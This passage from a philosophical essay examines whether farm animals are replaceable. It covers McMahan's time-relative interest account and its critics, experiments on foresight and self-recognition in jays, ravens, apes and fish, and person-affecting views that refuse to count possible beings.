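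The figures for adults raise what McMahan calls the problem of numbers. As with Singer's theory, if created welfare counts at all, enough new lives will outweigh one person's interest in living on. The new beings need not be people, since 61 new cows at 0.9 each would outweigh the adult's 54. McMahan says that any purely utilitarian theory that gives weight to impersonal reasons must permit killing a person for the sake of some number of well-off individuals, even animals. This is one of his reasons for rejecting utilitarianism.

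McMahan therefore adds deontological constraints, which are moral bars on doing certain things to an individual even when doing them would produce more good. One constraint forbids killing individuals who have not made themselves liable to be killed. Its strength depends on the victim's moral status, which comes in degrees and depends on the victim's psychological capacities. The constraint is strong for persons, weaker for cows and infants, and possibly absent for fetuses. He does not think any constraint is absolute, so replacing a person could in principle be permissible in extreme circumstances. He thinks it may be enough if this is never permissible in practice.

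### How much depends on the constraints

McMahan never thought that interests fully explain why killing a person is wrong. Someone who can live only one more day, and will spend it in bed, has only a very weak interest in living through that day. Killing him against his will would still be seriously wrong, and McMahan explains this by our duty to respect him as an autonomous person. McKerlie notes that if interests were the whole explanation, it would be more wrong to kill a person with more to look forward to, whereas most of us think that killing one competent adult is as wrong as killing another.

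So the constraint protects persons, and would do so even if the simple deprivation account were true. The time-relative account matters more for beings with low moral status, because there is little else to weigh against replacing them. But a cow's simple psychology lowers both its interest in living on and the strength of the constraint against killing it. This may look like counting the same fact twice, but McMahan can answer that how much a being loses and how stringent our duties to it are are separate matters, and that its psychology can affect both. He would still need to explain why a cow with the same interest in living on as an infant or a dying man should have a weaker claim against us than the man has.

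*Where's the Harm in Dying?* objects that McMahan separates the wrongness of killing too sharply from the harm. It proposes that death harms us by taking away our vital powers, as blindness takes away the power of sight. Death would then harm people with bright prospects and people with poor prospects roughly equally, even if it is a greater misfortune for some of them. This makes it easier to explain why killing one person is as wrong as killing another. If a hen's vital powers are good for the hen, the proposal also implies that death harms the hen, however weak its psychological connection to its future. But it does not settle whether a second hen's life can compensate for that harm.

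### Interests that never arise

When the farmer kills a calf, she frustrates its weak present interest in next summer's grazing. But by next summer the calf would have had a much stronger interest in grazing. Why should she ignore that interest just because the killing prevents it from existing? Nils Holtug and Hilary Greaves have accused McMahan of "actualism", the view that only interests that exist at some time matter. They think this view leads him to leave out satisfactions that seem important.

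McMahan denies being an actualist. He argues that actualism cannot guide choices that determine which beings or interests will exist, and that it tends to justify whatever we choose. He instead distinguishes between dependent interests, which exist only if we act in a certain way, and independent interests, which will exist anyway. If you set a bomb that injures a child in a hundred years, the child's interest in avoiding injury does not depend on your setting the bomb, so it counts fully against setting it. The calf's interest next summer will exist only if the farmer spares the calf.

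Some dependent interests clearly matter. McMahan imagines a fetus with a condition that will kill it painlessly unless someone treats it now. In one version, treatment leads to some weeks of moderate suffering, then a few neutral years, then many years of happiness. In another, it leads to some weeks of mild pleasure, then some neutral years, then months of intense suffering and death. The fetus has almost no present interest in anything so distant. Yet McMahan suspects most people would treat it in the first version, and he believes we should not treat it in the second.

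If future benefits counted as much as future suffering, however, we would have strong reasons against abortion and even contraception, since each prevents someone from having and satisfying interests. McMahan therefore considers an asymmetry in which future suffering gives us reasons whether or not anyone has a present interest in avoiding it, while future benefits give us reasons only in proportion to a being's present interest in having them.

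This seems to imply that we should prevent even happy lives, because they contain some suffering and their pleasures don't count. McMahan answers that pleasures can offset suffering without giving us a reason to create the life that contains them. He adds that later pleasure cannot compensate a being for earlier suffering if the being is hardly connected to itself even from one moment to the next, because it is as if the pleasure belonged to another individual. He thinks such beings, unlike persons, are mere containers for pleasure and suffering, and so are replaceable. Some animals may be like this, but he does not say which.

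The asymmetry creates an unexpected problem for replacing cows, whose connections are weak but not negligible. If a new cow's happiness gives us no reason at all to create it, its life counts for 0 instead of 0.9 and cannot make up for frustrating even a weak interest. McMahan prefers a weaker asymmetry, on which the benefits in a created life give us some reason to create it, though less reason than benefits that satisfy a present interest. Without that weaker version, he could not defend even limited replaceability. The many people who deny that we have any reason to create happy beings can accept the rest of his account and still reject replacement.

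McKerlie makes a related objection about abortion. McMahan's conclusion depends on the asymmetry, which the idea of time-relative interests does not explain. Once we had an explanation, we might no longer need the time-relative account. The objection is strong because McMahan himself worried that he could not justify the asymmetry.

John Broome suggests another way to give weight to what an infant loses. He says that, from his present standpoint, dying as a baby would have been a great loss to him. McMahan replies that death in infancy can never frustrate such a backward-looking interest, because no adult would then exist to have it. He adds that if such interests could count against infanticide, they would also count against contraception, since adults are just as glad that their parents conceived them.

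### Injury before birth

If a fetus has hardly any interest in its future life, it also seems to have hardly any interest in avoiding an injury that will harm it later. But it would clearly be wrong to inject a fetus with a drug that causes it severe harm twenty years later. McMahan originally answered that the drug frustrates the strong interests of the adult whom the fetus will become, whereas abortion does not, because that adult never exists. McKerlie points out that this answer makes McMahan's view less distinctive. The view had seemed distinctive because it isolated the fetus from its later life, but counting present and future interests together leads to the same conclusions as the simple account in most cases.

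McMahan now thinks that his original answer fails in many cases. He imagines a pregnant woman who refuses to take folic acid and takes a sauna every day, although she knows that this raises the risk of spina bifida, a defect of the spine. Her daughter is born with a serious case. Because of her condition, the daughter meets different people, does different work and comes to care about different things. If she could compare her life with the healthier one she might have had, she might reasonably prefer her own, because the other would lack her husband, her children and most of what she values. On balance, therefore, her mother has not frustrated the daughter's actual interests. McMahan calls this the Divergent Lives Problem.

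He concludes that injuring a fetus in this way is morally similar to creating a less well-off person instead of a better-off one, as the second of Parfit's two women did. His account implies no significant moral difference between the two acts if each results in a lifetime welfare of 1,000 instead of 1,300. He concedes that most people think injuring the fetus is worse. But since he is sure that injuring the fetus is seriously wrong, he infers that creating the less well-off person must be more seriously wrong than people usually think.

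McKerlie asks why the daughter's preference for her actual life should settle what is in her time-relative interest. We can say that a healthier life would have been objectively better for her as a whole, and he sees no reason why her interests at a particular time couldn't be objective in the same way. If those interests can be objective, McMahan might be able to keep his original answer.

The problem hardly arises for farm animals. If someone damages a chick in the egg so that the hen limps for life, the hen does not acquire a different vocation or values that would give it a reason to prefer its actual life. It wants the same grain and dust baths it would have wanted uninjured, but walking to them hurts, so McMahan's first explanation of prenatal injury still works for hens.

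### Verdicts that change with time

Broome's main objection concerns a doctor with two patients, a newborn baby and a young adult. Each has a disease that will cause no trouble for thirty years and then kill, and the doctor can treat only one. If she goes by their present interests, she should treat the adult. In thirty years, however, the baby will be a young adult with a long life ahead, while the other patient will have much less to lose. She would then wish she had treated the baby, and should reverse her decision if she could, which Broome calls incoherent.

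Millum replies that we should assess each death by the victim's interests at the time of death, which means treating the baby. McMahan does not accept that there is only one correct time from which to assess an interest. He can still reach the same decision, because both patients will be alive in thirty years whatever the doctor does. The interests they will have then are independent of her choice, and she should take them into account now.

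In a later example, Broome imagines a woman of thirty who foresees that at ninety she will need painful treatment to live to ninety-five. He supposes that at ninety-five she will remember being thirty but hardly remember being ninety. She would then have an interest at thirty in ensuring that she accepts the treatment, even though having it would be against her interest at ninety. McMahan answers that the case is impossible as Broome describes it. Any memories of being thirty that she has at ninety-five must already have been in her brain at ninety, so they also connect her at ninety to herself at ninety-five.

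Even if someone could repair the example, McMahan thinks such conflicts are acceptable. He recalls Parfit's young Russian socialist, who expects to inherit land and fears that he will lose his ideals. The man signs a document that will give the land away, and arranges that only his wife can revoke it. It seems rational for him to frustrate an interest he will have later. This is a good reply when people are planning for themselves, but it would not help a doctor choosing between patients, and for that case McMahan needs the point about independent interests.

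If interests at several times count, we also need to know how to combine them, and we can't simply add them up. Suppose two people die, aged 20 and 40, who would each have lived another twenty equally good years. The older has had twice as many years in which to have an interest in surviving, but that does not make his death twice as bad. It seems better to count each person's interest in an event once, at the time when it is or will be strongest. For most deaths, that is the time of death, while for an injury before birth it is usually some time in adulthood.

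### Campbell's three options

The philosopher Tim Campbell has a different objection, which McMahan, in *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account* (2019), sets out and answers. Suppose that we can decide when two newborns, Alex and Ben, will die:

| | Option X | Option Y | Option Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex dies | in infancy | at 30 | at 70 |
| Ben dies | at 80 | at 80 | in infancy |

Y seems better than X, because Alex gets thirty years of life and Ben loses nothing. Z seems better than Y if saving a young adult matters more than saving a newborn, as McMahan believes. But X seems better than Z, because if only one child can grow up, we should choose the one who will live to 80 instead of 70. These judgments form a cycle, and Campbell thinks we should escape it by giving up the belief that a young adult's death matters more than a newborn's.

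McMahan accepts the circle and argues that it is harmless, because Alex's years do not have the same weight in every comparison. If we must choose between Y and Z, Alex will live to at least 30 in either case, and at 30 he will have a strong interest in the next forty years. With the illustrative figures, those years count for 40 × 0.9 = 36. Ben's eighty years are like a benefit to a possible person, so they count for only 80 × 0.2 = 16. But if we must choose between X and Z, either child may die before having any significant interest in living on, so we should choose the longer life.

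Campbell then asks which option we should choose when all three are available. McMahan chooses Y, which gives the children 110 years of life between them, compared with 80 for X and 70 for Z. If X were unavailable, he would choose Z instead. This breaks a widely accepted rule of rational choice, that removing an option we would not have chosen should not change what we choose. McMahan says the rule does not hold in such cases. When X is possible, Alex cannot reasonably complain that we chose Y rather than Z, because if we had ruled out Y for his sake, we would have had to choose X, and he would have died as an infant.

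McMahan's reply is consistent, but it has the real drawback that Alex's claim to forty more years can weaken merely because we could have let him die at the start. The reply does not help a farmer revive Leslie Stephen's defence of bacon by arguing that her calf cannot complain about being killed at two, on the grounds that she could have declined to breed it. Alex's complaint fails because letting him live to 70 would have deprived Ben of his whole life. McMahan adds that if we cause a being to have an interest in some benefit, we then have a reason not to frustrate that interest, even though it exists only because of us. So if the farmer could breed the calf and also spare it, she cannot justify killing it by saying that she might never have bred it.

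### Killing animals that are not self-aware

In *Duty and the Beast* (2019), the philosopher Andy Lamey uses McMahan's account to argue against eating meat. His opponents are the "new omnivores", who accept the philosophical case for protecting animals but deny that it requires us to stop eating them. According to Metapsychology's review, Lamey argues that animals have a time-relative interest in their futures and that killing them for food is wrong because it prevents them from fulfilling that interest.

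Some continuity of mind is enough to give an animal such an interest, even if the animal is not aware of itself and has never thought about tomorrow. This is an advantage over preference utilitarianism, on which killing a merely conscious hen does not count against the hen's own interests. On McMahan's account, killing the hen takes away something in which it had a stake, and the farmer needs a justification to set against that loss.

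The farmer may still be able to justify killing the animal, since a weak interest is easier to outweigh than a strong one. Convenience is a poor reason if she could get by just as well without killing it. If she appeals to the animal that will replace it, her case depends on how strongly the first animal was connected to its own future. Suppose created welfare again counts at 0.2 and each new cow would have as good a life as the one lost. If the connection is 0.1, a replacement counts for twice as much as the interest that the killing frustrates. If it is 0.5, she would need three new cows to justify killing one, even before counting McMahan's constraint in the cow's favor.

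## What experiments show about animals' grasp of their own future

McMahan's discount for weak connection to the future and Singer's distinction between persons and merely conscious animals both depend on facts about animal minds. Singer finds it hard to say confidently which animals are conscious but not self-aware, though he thinks it reasonable to suppose that some are.

### Jays that store breakfast

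An animal can do something useful for its future without having the future in mind. For example, a bird may hide seeds simply because it has an urge to. *Episodic memory in animals?* (Zentall, 2025) discusses the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which holds that only humans can anticipate a need they don't currently have and act to meet it.

In 2007, Raby and colleagues challenged the hypothesis with an experiment on California scrub-jays, members of the crow family that store food. Amodio, Brea and colleagues describe the design in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (2021). On six days, each jay spent the morning in one of two compartments, one that always had food for the first two hours and one that never did. On the sixth evening, the jays could store food in both compartments for the only time, and they stored more where they had gone without breakfast.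 In a second version, one compartment offered peanuts in the mornings and the other offered kibble, and the jays stored more of each food where it had been missing. Science News' *Bird Plans* reports that the first test involved eight birds, which could eat their fill before storing the rest.

Raby's jays had only one chance to store food, so they had no earlier success to repeat. With more chances, they might have learned a habit, since a bird that stores peanuts somewhere and later finds them useful may do it again with no thought of the next morning. In other experiments, researchers let jays eat one food until they had little appetite for it, and the birds still stored that food where they would lack it later. A present craving can't explain this, but a learned habit can, because those birds stored and recovered food several times.

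The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested a simpler explanation of Raby's result. Jays may tend to store a food wherever they have not found it before, which spreads out their supplies in case a thief raids one place. To test this, Amodio and colleagues let Eurasian jays into one of three compartments each morning for nine days. The compartment changed every three days and the food every two, so a bird that expected the pattern to continue should have stored food in different places from one that was only spreading it out.

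Neither prediction held in either of two experiments with six birds each. In the second, a jay called Quito put nine items in one compartment and eight in each of the others. The researchers calculated how probable each explanation was, given the data and the alternatives they considered. The explanation that the compartment made no difference had a probability of 0.997 in the first experiment and 0.72 in the second. In the second, spreading out had a probability of 0.16 and planning 0.002.

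This does not refute Raby's result, because the species was different, the birds could watch one another using the compartments, and they may have found the changing schedule too hard to follow. Amodio and colleagues want researchers to repeat both studies. For now, the best evidence that jays plan for the morning comes from a small number of birds.

If Raby's jays did have the next morning in mind, a painless killing overnight would have frustrated their preferences about it, and Singer could not call them merely conscious. McMahan's discount would change less, because it concerns years, and the jays' intention, though a real psychological connection, links only an evening to the next morning.

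### Tools for later

Jays may be good at storing food without being good at planning in general, so researchers have also tested animals with tools. Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, tested bonobos and orangutans, five of each according to Scientific American. Each ape learned to use a tool to get food from an apparatus. The experimenters then blocked the apparatus, let the ape choose from one useful object and three useless ones, and sent it to a waiting room for an hour. The ape could get the food if it took the useful object with it and brought it back. The apes did this more often than chance would predict, even when the wait was fourteen hours or they could not see the apparatus while choosing.

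Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) adapted the test for ravens in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*. National Geographic's *We Knew Ravens Are Smart. But Not This Smart* (2017) describes how five captive birds learned to put a tool into a box to release a piece of dog kibble. The researchers removed the tool and the box, offered the ravens a choice of objects an hour later, and returned the box fifteen minutes after that. The ravens chose the tool nearly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. With a 17-hour delay, they chose it 89 per cent of the time, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists say ravens display foresight, a trait thought unique to apes*. They also learned to save a bottle cap that they could trade for food.

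Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, argues that animals with no foresight could have produced both sets of results. He simulated animals that cannot imagine the future and learn only from what follows what. In his model, anything that regularly leads to food acquires a value of its own, as a click does for a rabbit whose trainer always clicks before feeding it. Each time one thing leads to another, the value of the earlier one changes as follows:

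new value = old value + 0.2 × (value of what follows − old value)

Suppose that food is worth 6, that the box and the tool start at 0, and that each repetition moves the value of each one a fifth of the way toward the value of what follows it. The first time the raven uses the tool in the box and gets food, the box's value rises to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The next time, the tool's value rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24, because the box already has some value, and the box's value then rises to 1.2 + 0.2 × (6 − 1.2) = 2.16. After enough repetitions the tool is worth almost as much as the food, and the raven will pick it up without thinking of the box.

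The ravens had 35 training trials with the bottle cap, and they could learn beforehand that the other objects earned nothing. Lind's simulated ravens also chose the right object over a small piece of food, as the real ones did. His simulated apes, which had less training, did worse than his simulated ravens, and this too matched the real results. But the real ravens did better with the tool than the simulated ones.

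Mulcahy and Call had tried to rule out this kind of learning in their last experiment, where an ape that came back with the right tool received food without having to use it. If the apes were drawn to the tool only because they associated it with food, they should have kept bringing it, but they did so only 2 times out of 16. Lind finds this result hard to interpret because the connection between tool and food was less clear than before and two of the four apes never attempted the task.

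The results in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* are harder to explain by attraction to a particular object. Three of four crows chose different tools depending on which apparatus they had seen someone set up. But they may have learned to take one tool after seeing one apparatus and another after seeing the other. This sample is small too, because five other crows had failed the initial training.

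Lind shows that success in these tests does not prove foresight, but not that apes and ravens lack it. His explanation would matter more to Singer than to McMahan. An animal that picks up a stone because stones have come to seem valuable need not have any preference about the future, so in Singer's terms it could still be merely conscious. But the animal retains what it has learned, and on McMahan's account, retaining a belief or disposition connects an animal to its later self.

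### Remembering what happened

Memories connect animals to their past selves, so they also bear on McMahan's discount. Jays can keep track of which food they hid, where, and how long ago. In an experiment that Zentall describes, they searched for hidden worms after 4 hours but searched much less after 124 hours, when they had reason to expect the worms to be rotten. Zentall doesn't think this proves that the jays remembered hiding the worms. We can know what happened in Philadelphia on 4 July 1776 without remembering it, and a jay might likewise know where the worms are and whether they are fresh without remembering hiding them.

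Zentall prefers to test animals with an unexpected question about something they had no reason to memorise, like asking someone what she had for dinner last night. In one experiment, pigeons learned to choose a red light if they had just been fed and a green light if they had not. They separately learned that vertical lines led to food and horizontal lines did not. When the coloured lights unexpectedly appeared after this second task, the pigeons chose correctly over 66 per cent of the time. This rose to over 80 per cent when the lines had led to the opposite of the usual outcome.

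In a 2024 experiment, rats learned to pick out the third-from-last smell in a sequence whose length varied. In a separate task they searched a maze for food, and one day the lids covering the food were scented for the first time. When the researchers unexpectedly tested them on these smells, all the rats picked the third from last. Zentall infers that they replayed the sequence in their minds.

These tests mostly cover short intervals. Zentall replies that a memory of an episode can be recent, as when we retrace our steps to find keys we put down a few minutes ago. He is right about that, but McMahan's discount also depends on how long the connections last. A rat that can replay the last few minutes may still be only weakly connected to itself a year from now.

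### Fish that recognise themselves

In the mirror test, an experimenter marks an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, then watches whether the animal tries to remove it. About 40 per cent of chimpanzees pass. Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues tested cleaner wrasse, small fish that eat parasites off larger ones, in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (2022). The researchers injected a brown mark resembling a parasite under the skin of each fish's throat. All 14 fish scraped their throats when they had a mirror, and none did without one. Counting an earlier study, 17 of 18 cleaner wrasse have passed.

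Critics had suggested several ways in which a fish could pass without recognising itself, and Kohda and colleagues designed controls for them:

| Possible explanation | What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The mark itches | Injected it deeper in six fish | These fish scraped with or without a mirror, unlike fish with the usual shallow mark |
| Any visible mark causes scraping | Used blue and green marks on six fish | None scraped |
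| Seeing any marked fish causes scraping | Let six marked fish see one another through glass | None scraped |
| The fish are only used to a mirror in one place | Moved the mirror to the other end of the tank | None of six attacked its reflection |
| Scraping requires no experience of mirrors | Marked nine fish that had never seen a mirror | Five scraped, but less often than experienced fish |

The last result is the weakest, because fish that had never seen a mirror would not be expected to recognise themselves so quickly. Kohda and colleagues answer that two hours may be long enough to learn, and that nobody has tested enough chimpanzees new to mirrors to allow a comparison. *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* had responded to the earlier study by questioning whether the fish's odd movements in front of the mirror were attempts to examine themselves.

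A later experiment with photographs helps answer this doubt. *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces* reports that wrasse that had never used a mirror attacked pictures of themselves and of strangers. After passing the mirror test, they were much less aggressive towards their own picture. A photograph does not move when the fish moves, so the wrasse must have remembered something about how they look.

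Kohda and colleagues conclude that we must revise either our view of which animals are self-aware or our confidence in the mirror test. Which we revise may not matter much for replaceability. A fish that recognises its own throat is aware of its body now, but it may have no idea that it will exist next week. McMahan's discount does not depend on self-recognition either. Dogs have failed mirror tests but passed a version of the unexpected question, so an animal can fail to recognise itself and still remember what happened to it.

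### Hens and pigs

The evidence is thinner for the animals most people eat than for jays, ravens and cleaner wrasse. Kohda and colleagues list pigs among the species with clearly negative results in mirror tests. But their own cleaner wrasse ignored blue and green marks, so an animal may fail because it does not care about the mark. Pigs are often muddy and may have little reason to investigate a spot. A pig could also learn to find food with a mirror without recognising itself, just by learning how places in the mirror correspond to places in the pen.

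Chickens can keep absent things in mind, at least briefly. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* reports that chicks with no relevant experience can get around a barrier by first moving away from what they want, and can work out which of two screens might hide an object. These abilities involve only the next few seconds. If a hen passed up a little food now for more later, that would be weak evidence that she was looking further ahead. Lind points out that shore crabs and sunfish reject small prey when larger prey are plentiful, and his model produces the same behaviour by learning alone.

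Zentall lists pigeons, but not hens or pigs, among the animals that pass the unexpected-question test. Anyone who assigns a hen a figure for its connection to its future is therefore largely guessing, though the omission is not evidence that hens or pigs have poor memories.

### Wanting breakfast and wanting to live

The philosopher R. G. Frey denied that animals have desires. He held that wanting something requires a belief that one lacks it, and that having a belief requires language. Fuller replies that nobody needs to think about a sentence to want to sneeze, and that Frey's argument would also deny babies a desire for milk. Fuller's reply seems right, so a hen may want grain, but it is much less clear whether she wants to go on living.

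In her response to Singer, Lori Gruen also argues that an animal with any interest that lasts over time has an interest in living, even if it has no concept of life or death. The cow in her example, heading for greener grass, can get there only if it stays alive.

But staying alive can be necessary for what we want without being something we want for its own sake. A prisoner who expects to be executed at dawn, and no longer cares whether he is, might still save some bread in case of a reprieve, because he would be hungry if he lived. His desire for breakfast is conditional on being alive, and gives him no reason to hope for the reprieve. A jay's desire for breakfast may be conditional in the same way. Even if the jay plans, that does not show that it has a categorical desire, one that gives it a reason to go on living.

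Singer's distinction does not require an animal to have an explicit wish to live. If a hen wants to finish building a nest, killing it frustrates that preference. Evidence of foresight therefore counts in the hen's favour on his view, even if it falls well short of showing that hens value their lives as most people do.

### Acting under uncertainty

The case for giving chickens the benefit of the doubt, as Singer does, is that mistakenly killing a hen is worse than mistakenly sparing one. A farmer who spares a hen that is merely conscious loses a meal and some money, but if she kills and replaces a hen that is a person, she frustrates desires that, on Singer's view, an equally happy replacement does not make up for.

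We can weigh these mistakes by their probabilities. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that hens are persons, and that killing one would then frustrate desires worth 50 units. The expected loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 units, so the farmer should spare the hen unless killing it brings more than 2.5 units of benefit that she could not get otherwise. If the chance is only 1 per cent, the threshold falls to 0.5 units. The figure of 50 may also be too high, because a hen's desires for the future, if it has them, are probably weaker than a human's.

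The same reasoning applies if we use McMahan's discount and draw no line between persons and other beings. If a hen's connection to its future is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, its expected connection is 0.3. If new lives again count at 0.2 of their full value, the farmer would need two new hens to make up for killing one, although one would be enough if the connection is in fact 0.1.

Caution also has drawbacks on the total view, because a farmer who cannot afford to keep hens without killing them may give up farming, and then many contented hens will never live. Singer's reluctance to give fish the benefit of the doubt also needs reconsidering now that cleaner wrasse have passed the mirror test more reliably than chimpanzees. Their success is poor evidence that fish think about the future, but it is some reason to be less confident about which animals are merely conscious.

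## Refusing to count possible beings, and rights against being killed

Singer and McMahan both make a hen's protection depend on how far its mind reaches into the future, and nobody knows much about that. Other philosophers reject replacement for hens and people alike. Some refuse to count the happiness of beings who will exist only if we choose to create them. Others hold that animals have a right to life, and that we may not kill them just because other beings would gain more than they would lose.

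### Višak's case for ignoring the second hen

Višak (2013) defends the prior-existence view in *Killing Happy Animals*. Her 2011 dissertation of the same title calls the beings whose welfare this view counts "necessary" and the rest "contingent". The farmer's first hen is necessary and the second is contingent. Suppose the first hen would still have had 40 units of pleasure and the farmer gets 5 from eating it. Killing it then changes the welfare that counts by 5 − 40 = −35 units. The second hen's life does not change this sum, even if it contains 400 units.

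Višak needs a reason for leaving the second hen out. As Delon explains, views like hers start from the idea that beings who never exist have no welfare. In outline, the argument is:

1. The second hen's life can compensate for the first hen's loss only if it makes things better for someone.
2. Apart from people, whose gains we have already counted, it could do so only for the second hen.
3. Existing cannot be better for a hen than never existing, because a hen that never exists has no level of welfare to compare.
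4. Therefore, the second hen's life does not compensate for the first hen's loss.

Salt relied on something like step 3 when he rejected the idea of a bargain with unborn animals. The philosopher Jan Narveson supported this step in 1967 by asking whether a child is happier than he was before he was born, a question with no sensible answer. John Broome argues that if living were better for someone than never having lived, then never having lived would have been worse for her, which is impossible because she would not have existed.

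Višak can accept all this and still hold that death deprives the first hen of something, because that hen exists whether its life is shorter or longer, whereas the second hen would otherwise never exist.

### Whether existing can be better than never existing

Nils Holtug rejects step 3. He argues that we can compare existence with non-existence, so a being can benefit from coming into existence. Sebo summarises Holtug's essay in *The Ethics of Killing Animals*, a review of a collection that Višak co-edited. Holtug's view seems open to Broome's objection. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) defend the same view in *The Value of Existence* and explain how existence can be better for someone even though non-existence would not have been worse for them.

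Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that "better for" relates three things: having a certain life, never existing, and the individual for whom one is better than the other. On their view, a relation can hold only if everything it relates exists. States of affairs are abstract, so they exist even if they never come about, but a hen exists only if it lives. If the farmer breeds the second hen, all three things exist, and its life can be better for it than never existing. If she doesn't, the hen doesn't exist, so nothing can be worse for it. Broome assumes that if one outcome is better for someone, the other would have been worse for them had it come about. This is true of ordinary benefits, where the individual exists in both outcomes, but Arrhenius and Rabinowicz see no reason to extend it to existence itself.

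This answers the charge of absurdity, but it does not explain how a contented life can be *better* for the hen than something that has no value for it. *The benefits of coming into existence* takes a middle position, which Parfit also held, that we can give a being a life that is good for it but not better for it than never existing. Delon thinks it is an open question whether a good of this kind could make up for a harm such as death.

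The dispute over step 3 matters less than it seems. If Holtug is right, the farmer benefits the second hen by breeding it, but she would make no one worse off by not breeding it. Višak could therefore accept the benefit but deny that we have any reason to provide it. If Holtug is wrong, a defender of the total view can reject step 1 instead, because on that view more happiness makes the world better whether or not it is better for anyone.

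Step 1 relies on the principle that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz test this principle with a choice between two futures. In one, everyone born from now on has an excellent life. In the other, the same number of different people have hellish lives. The choice makes no difference to anyone alive now. If existing can't be better or worse for anyone than never existing, neither future is better for anyone, so the principle implies that neither is better, which is surely wrong. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz avoid this result by rejecting step 3, and they report that most philosophers have rejected the principle instead. Either way, the argument against the second hen fails as it stands.

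### A hen whose life is pure misery

The same problem arises for a single animal. Suppose a breeder can sell an ornamental hen whose deformed skeleton will cause it untreatable agony from hatching to death. Its life would be worth −100 units, and the breeder would gain 5. On the prior-existence view, the hen's agony does not count against breeding it, because the hen will exist only if he breeds it. McMahan rejects the view partly for this reason. Parfit (2017) discusses a similar principle, that an act cannot be wrong if it would be worse for no one. If step 3 is true, that principle also permits breeding the hen.

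Višak could reply that the hen's pain counts fully once it has hatched, so the breeder would then have to kill it painlessly. But as Delon says of views like hers, this gives him no direct reason not to breed it. It would be strange if the breeder were allowed to hatch the hen on Monday but had to kill it on Tuesday for a reason he already knew on Monday.

The prior-existence view also protects contented hens less than it seems to. A fully automatic farm could breed hens, keep them contented and kill them at two, without anyone making a further decision. When its owner decides whether to switch it on, none of the hens exists yet, and none ever will if she leaves it off. The view therefore does not count the years they will enjoy or the years they will lose, and it permits her to switch the farm on for profit. It would also permit this if the machine kept the hens in misery. Višak can object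 to ordinary farming only because farmers decide to kill hens that already exist.

### Counting misery but not happiness

Most people want to count the ornamental hen's misery as a reason not to breed it, without counting a contented hen's happiness as a reason to breed that one. Rozas (2021), in *Two Asymmetries in Population and General Normative Ethics*, describes a related conflict in our intuitions. Whether we think a possible being's interests can outweigh those of existing beings depends on whether its life would be good or bad. If we can justify this difference, which philosophers call the asymmetry, we can condemn both the breeder and the farmer who replaces her hen.

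One justification for refusing to count possible beings is based on how an act looks from the point of view of the individual it affects. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, imagines a button that would bring a woman, Eve, into existence for 60 years of happiness without any suffering, and without making anyone else worse off. If nobody presses it, Eve never exists, so nothing counts against not pressing it from her point of view. If pressing it would instead create someone who lived in torment, that person would have a complaint.

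One could also compare creating someone with making a promise. We should not make promises we can't keep, but we have no reason to make promises just to keep them. Perhaps we likewise have reason to make a hen's life good only if there is going to be a hen. The comparison suits preferences better than pleasure, because keeping a promise only discharges a debt, whereas a hen that enjoys a dust bath gets something good that it was not owed. Singer used his debit view of preferences to explain the asymmetry, and it led him to the unwelcome conclusion that even an excellent life leaves a small debt.

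Any version of the asymmetry has drawbacks when we create many beings at once. Suppose a farmer can hatch 1,000 eggs and let all the hens live out their natural lives. One hen, she can't tell which, will have a life worth −100 units, and each of the others will have a life worth 40. Together the lives are worth 999 × 40 − 100 = 39,860 units. If only the miserable life counts, she must not hatch the eggs unless other people or animals would gain more than 100 units.

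A defender of the asymmetry might let the happiness of the 999 hens offset the misery of the one without counting in its own right. But if one hen's happiness can offset another's misery, the defender must explain why a new hen's happiness can't offset an old hen's loss of its future. The defender could reply that the happiness of contingent beings offsets only the misery of contingent beings. This would block replacement, but the restriction needs its own justification.

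Another problem arises when we can choose which being to create. The farmer can breed a hen whose life will be worth 60 units, a different hen whose life will be worth 100, or none. If breeding either hen were exactly as good as breeding none, the two hens would be equally good choices. But Parfit's case of the two women suggests that it is better to create the happier being. To avoid the contradiction, defenders of the asymmetry can say that breeding a happy hen is neither better nor worse than breeding none, nor exactly as good.

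This answer makes it harder to condemn replacement. Compare three outcomes:

| Outcome | First hen's whole life | Second hen's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Spare the first hen and breed none | 60 | none |
| Spare the first hen and breed another | 60 | 60 |
| Kill the first hen and breed a happier one | 20 | 100 |

Sparing the first hen and breeding another results in two hens and 120 units of welfare in total, as does killing the first and breeding a happier one, so a utilitarian should rank these outcomes equally. Sparing the first hen and breeding another is also no worse than sparing it and breeding none, since adding a happy hen makes nothing worse. Killing the first hen and breeding a happier one is therefore no worse than simply sparing it. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of the asymmetry has to stop ranking outcomes by total welfare, or limit the view to identifying who would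 have a complaint.

Sebo reports that Višak now defends a different theory, a "saturating-counterpart" form of utilitarianism. Such theories pair as many individuals as possible across two outcomes and treat each pair as if they were the same individual. The unhealthy child of Parfit's second woman then counts as worse off than the healthy child she could have had. If the farmer spares the first hen instead of replacing it, the first hen is its own counterpart and the second has none, so the second hen's happiness need not compensate for anything. But if the alternative is to breed nothing, the ornamental hen has no counterpart either, so the theory needs a further rule to count its misery.

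Parfit's case of the man whose brain hemispheres go into two different bodies raises another doubt, because it is unclear whether the surgeon has helped someone who already existed or created someone new. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, argues from such cases that views which treat helping existing people differently from creating new ones either face versions of the problems they were meant to avoid or fail to treat the two differently. In the same collection as Višak's essay, Shelly Kagan concludes that utilitarians should count the pleasure and pain of possible beings symmetrically, even though this makes at least some animals replaceable. That is a reasonable conclusion for a utilitarian, given the problems with the alternatives.

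### Miguel's restriction

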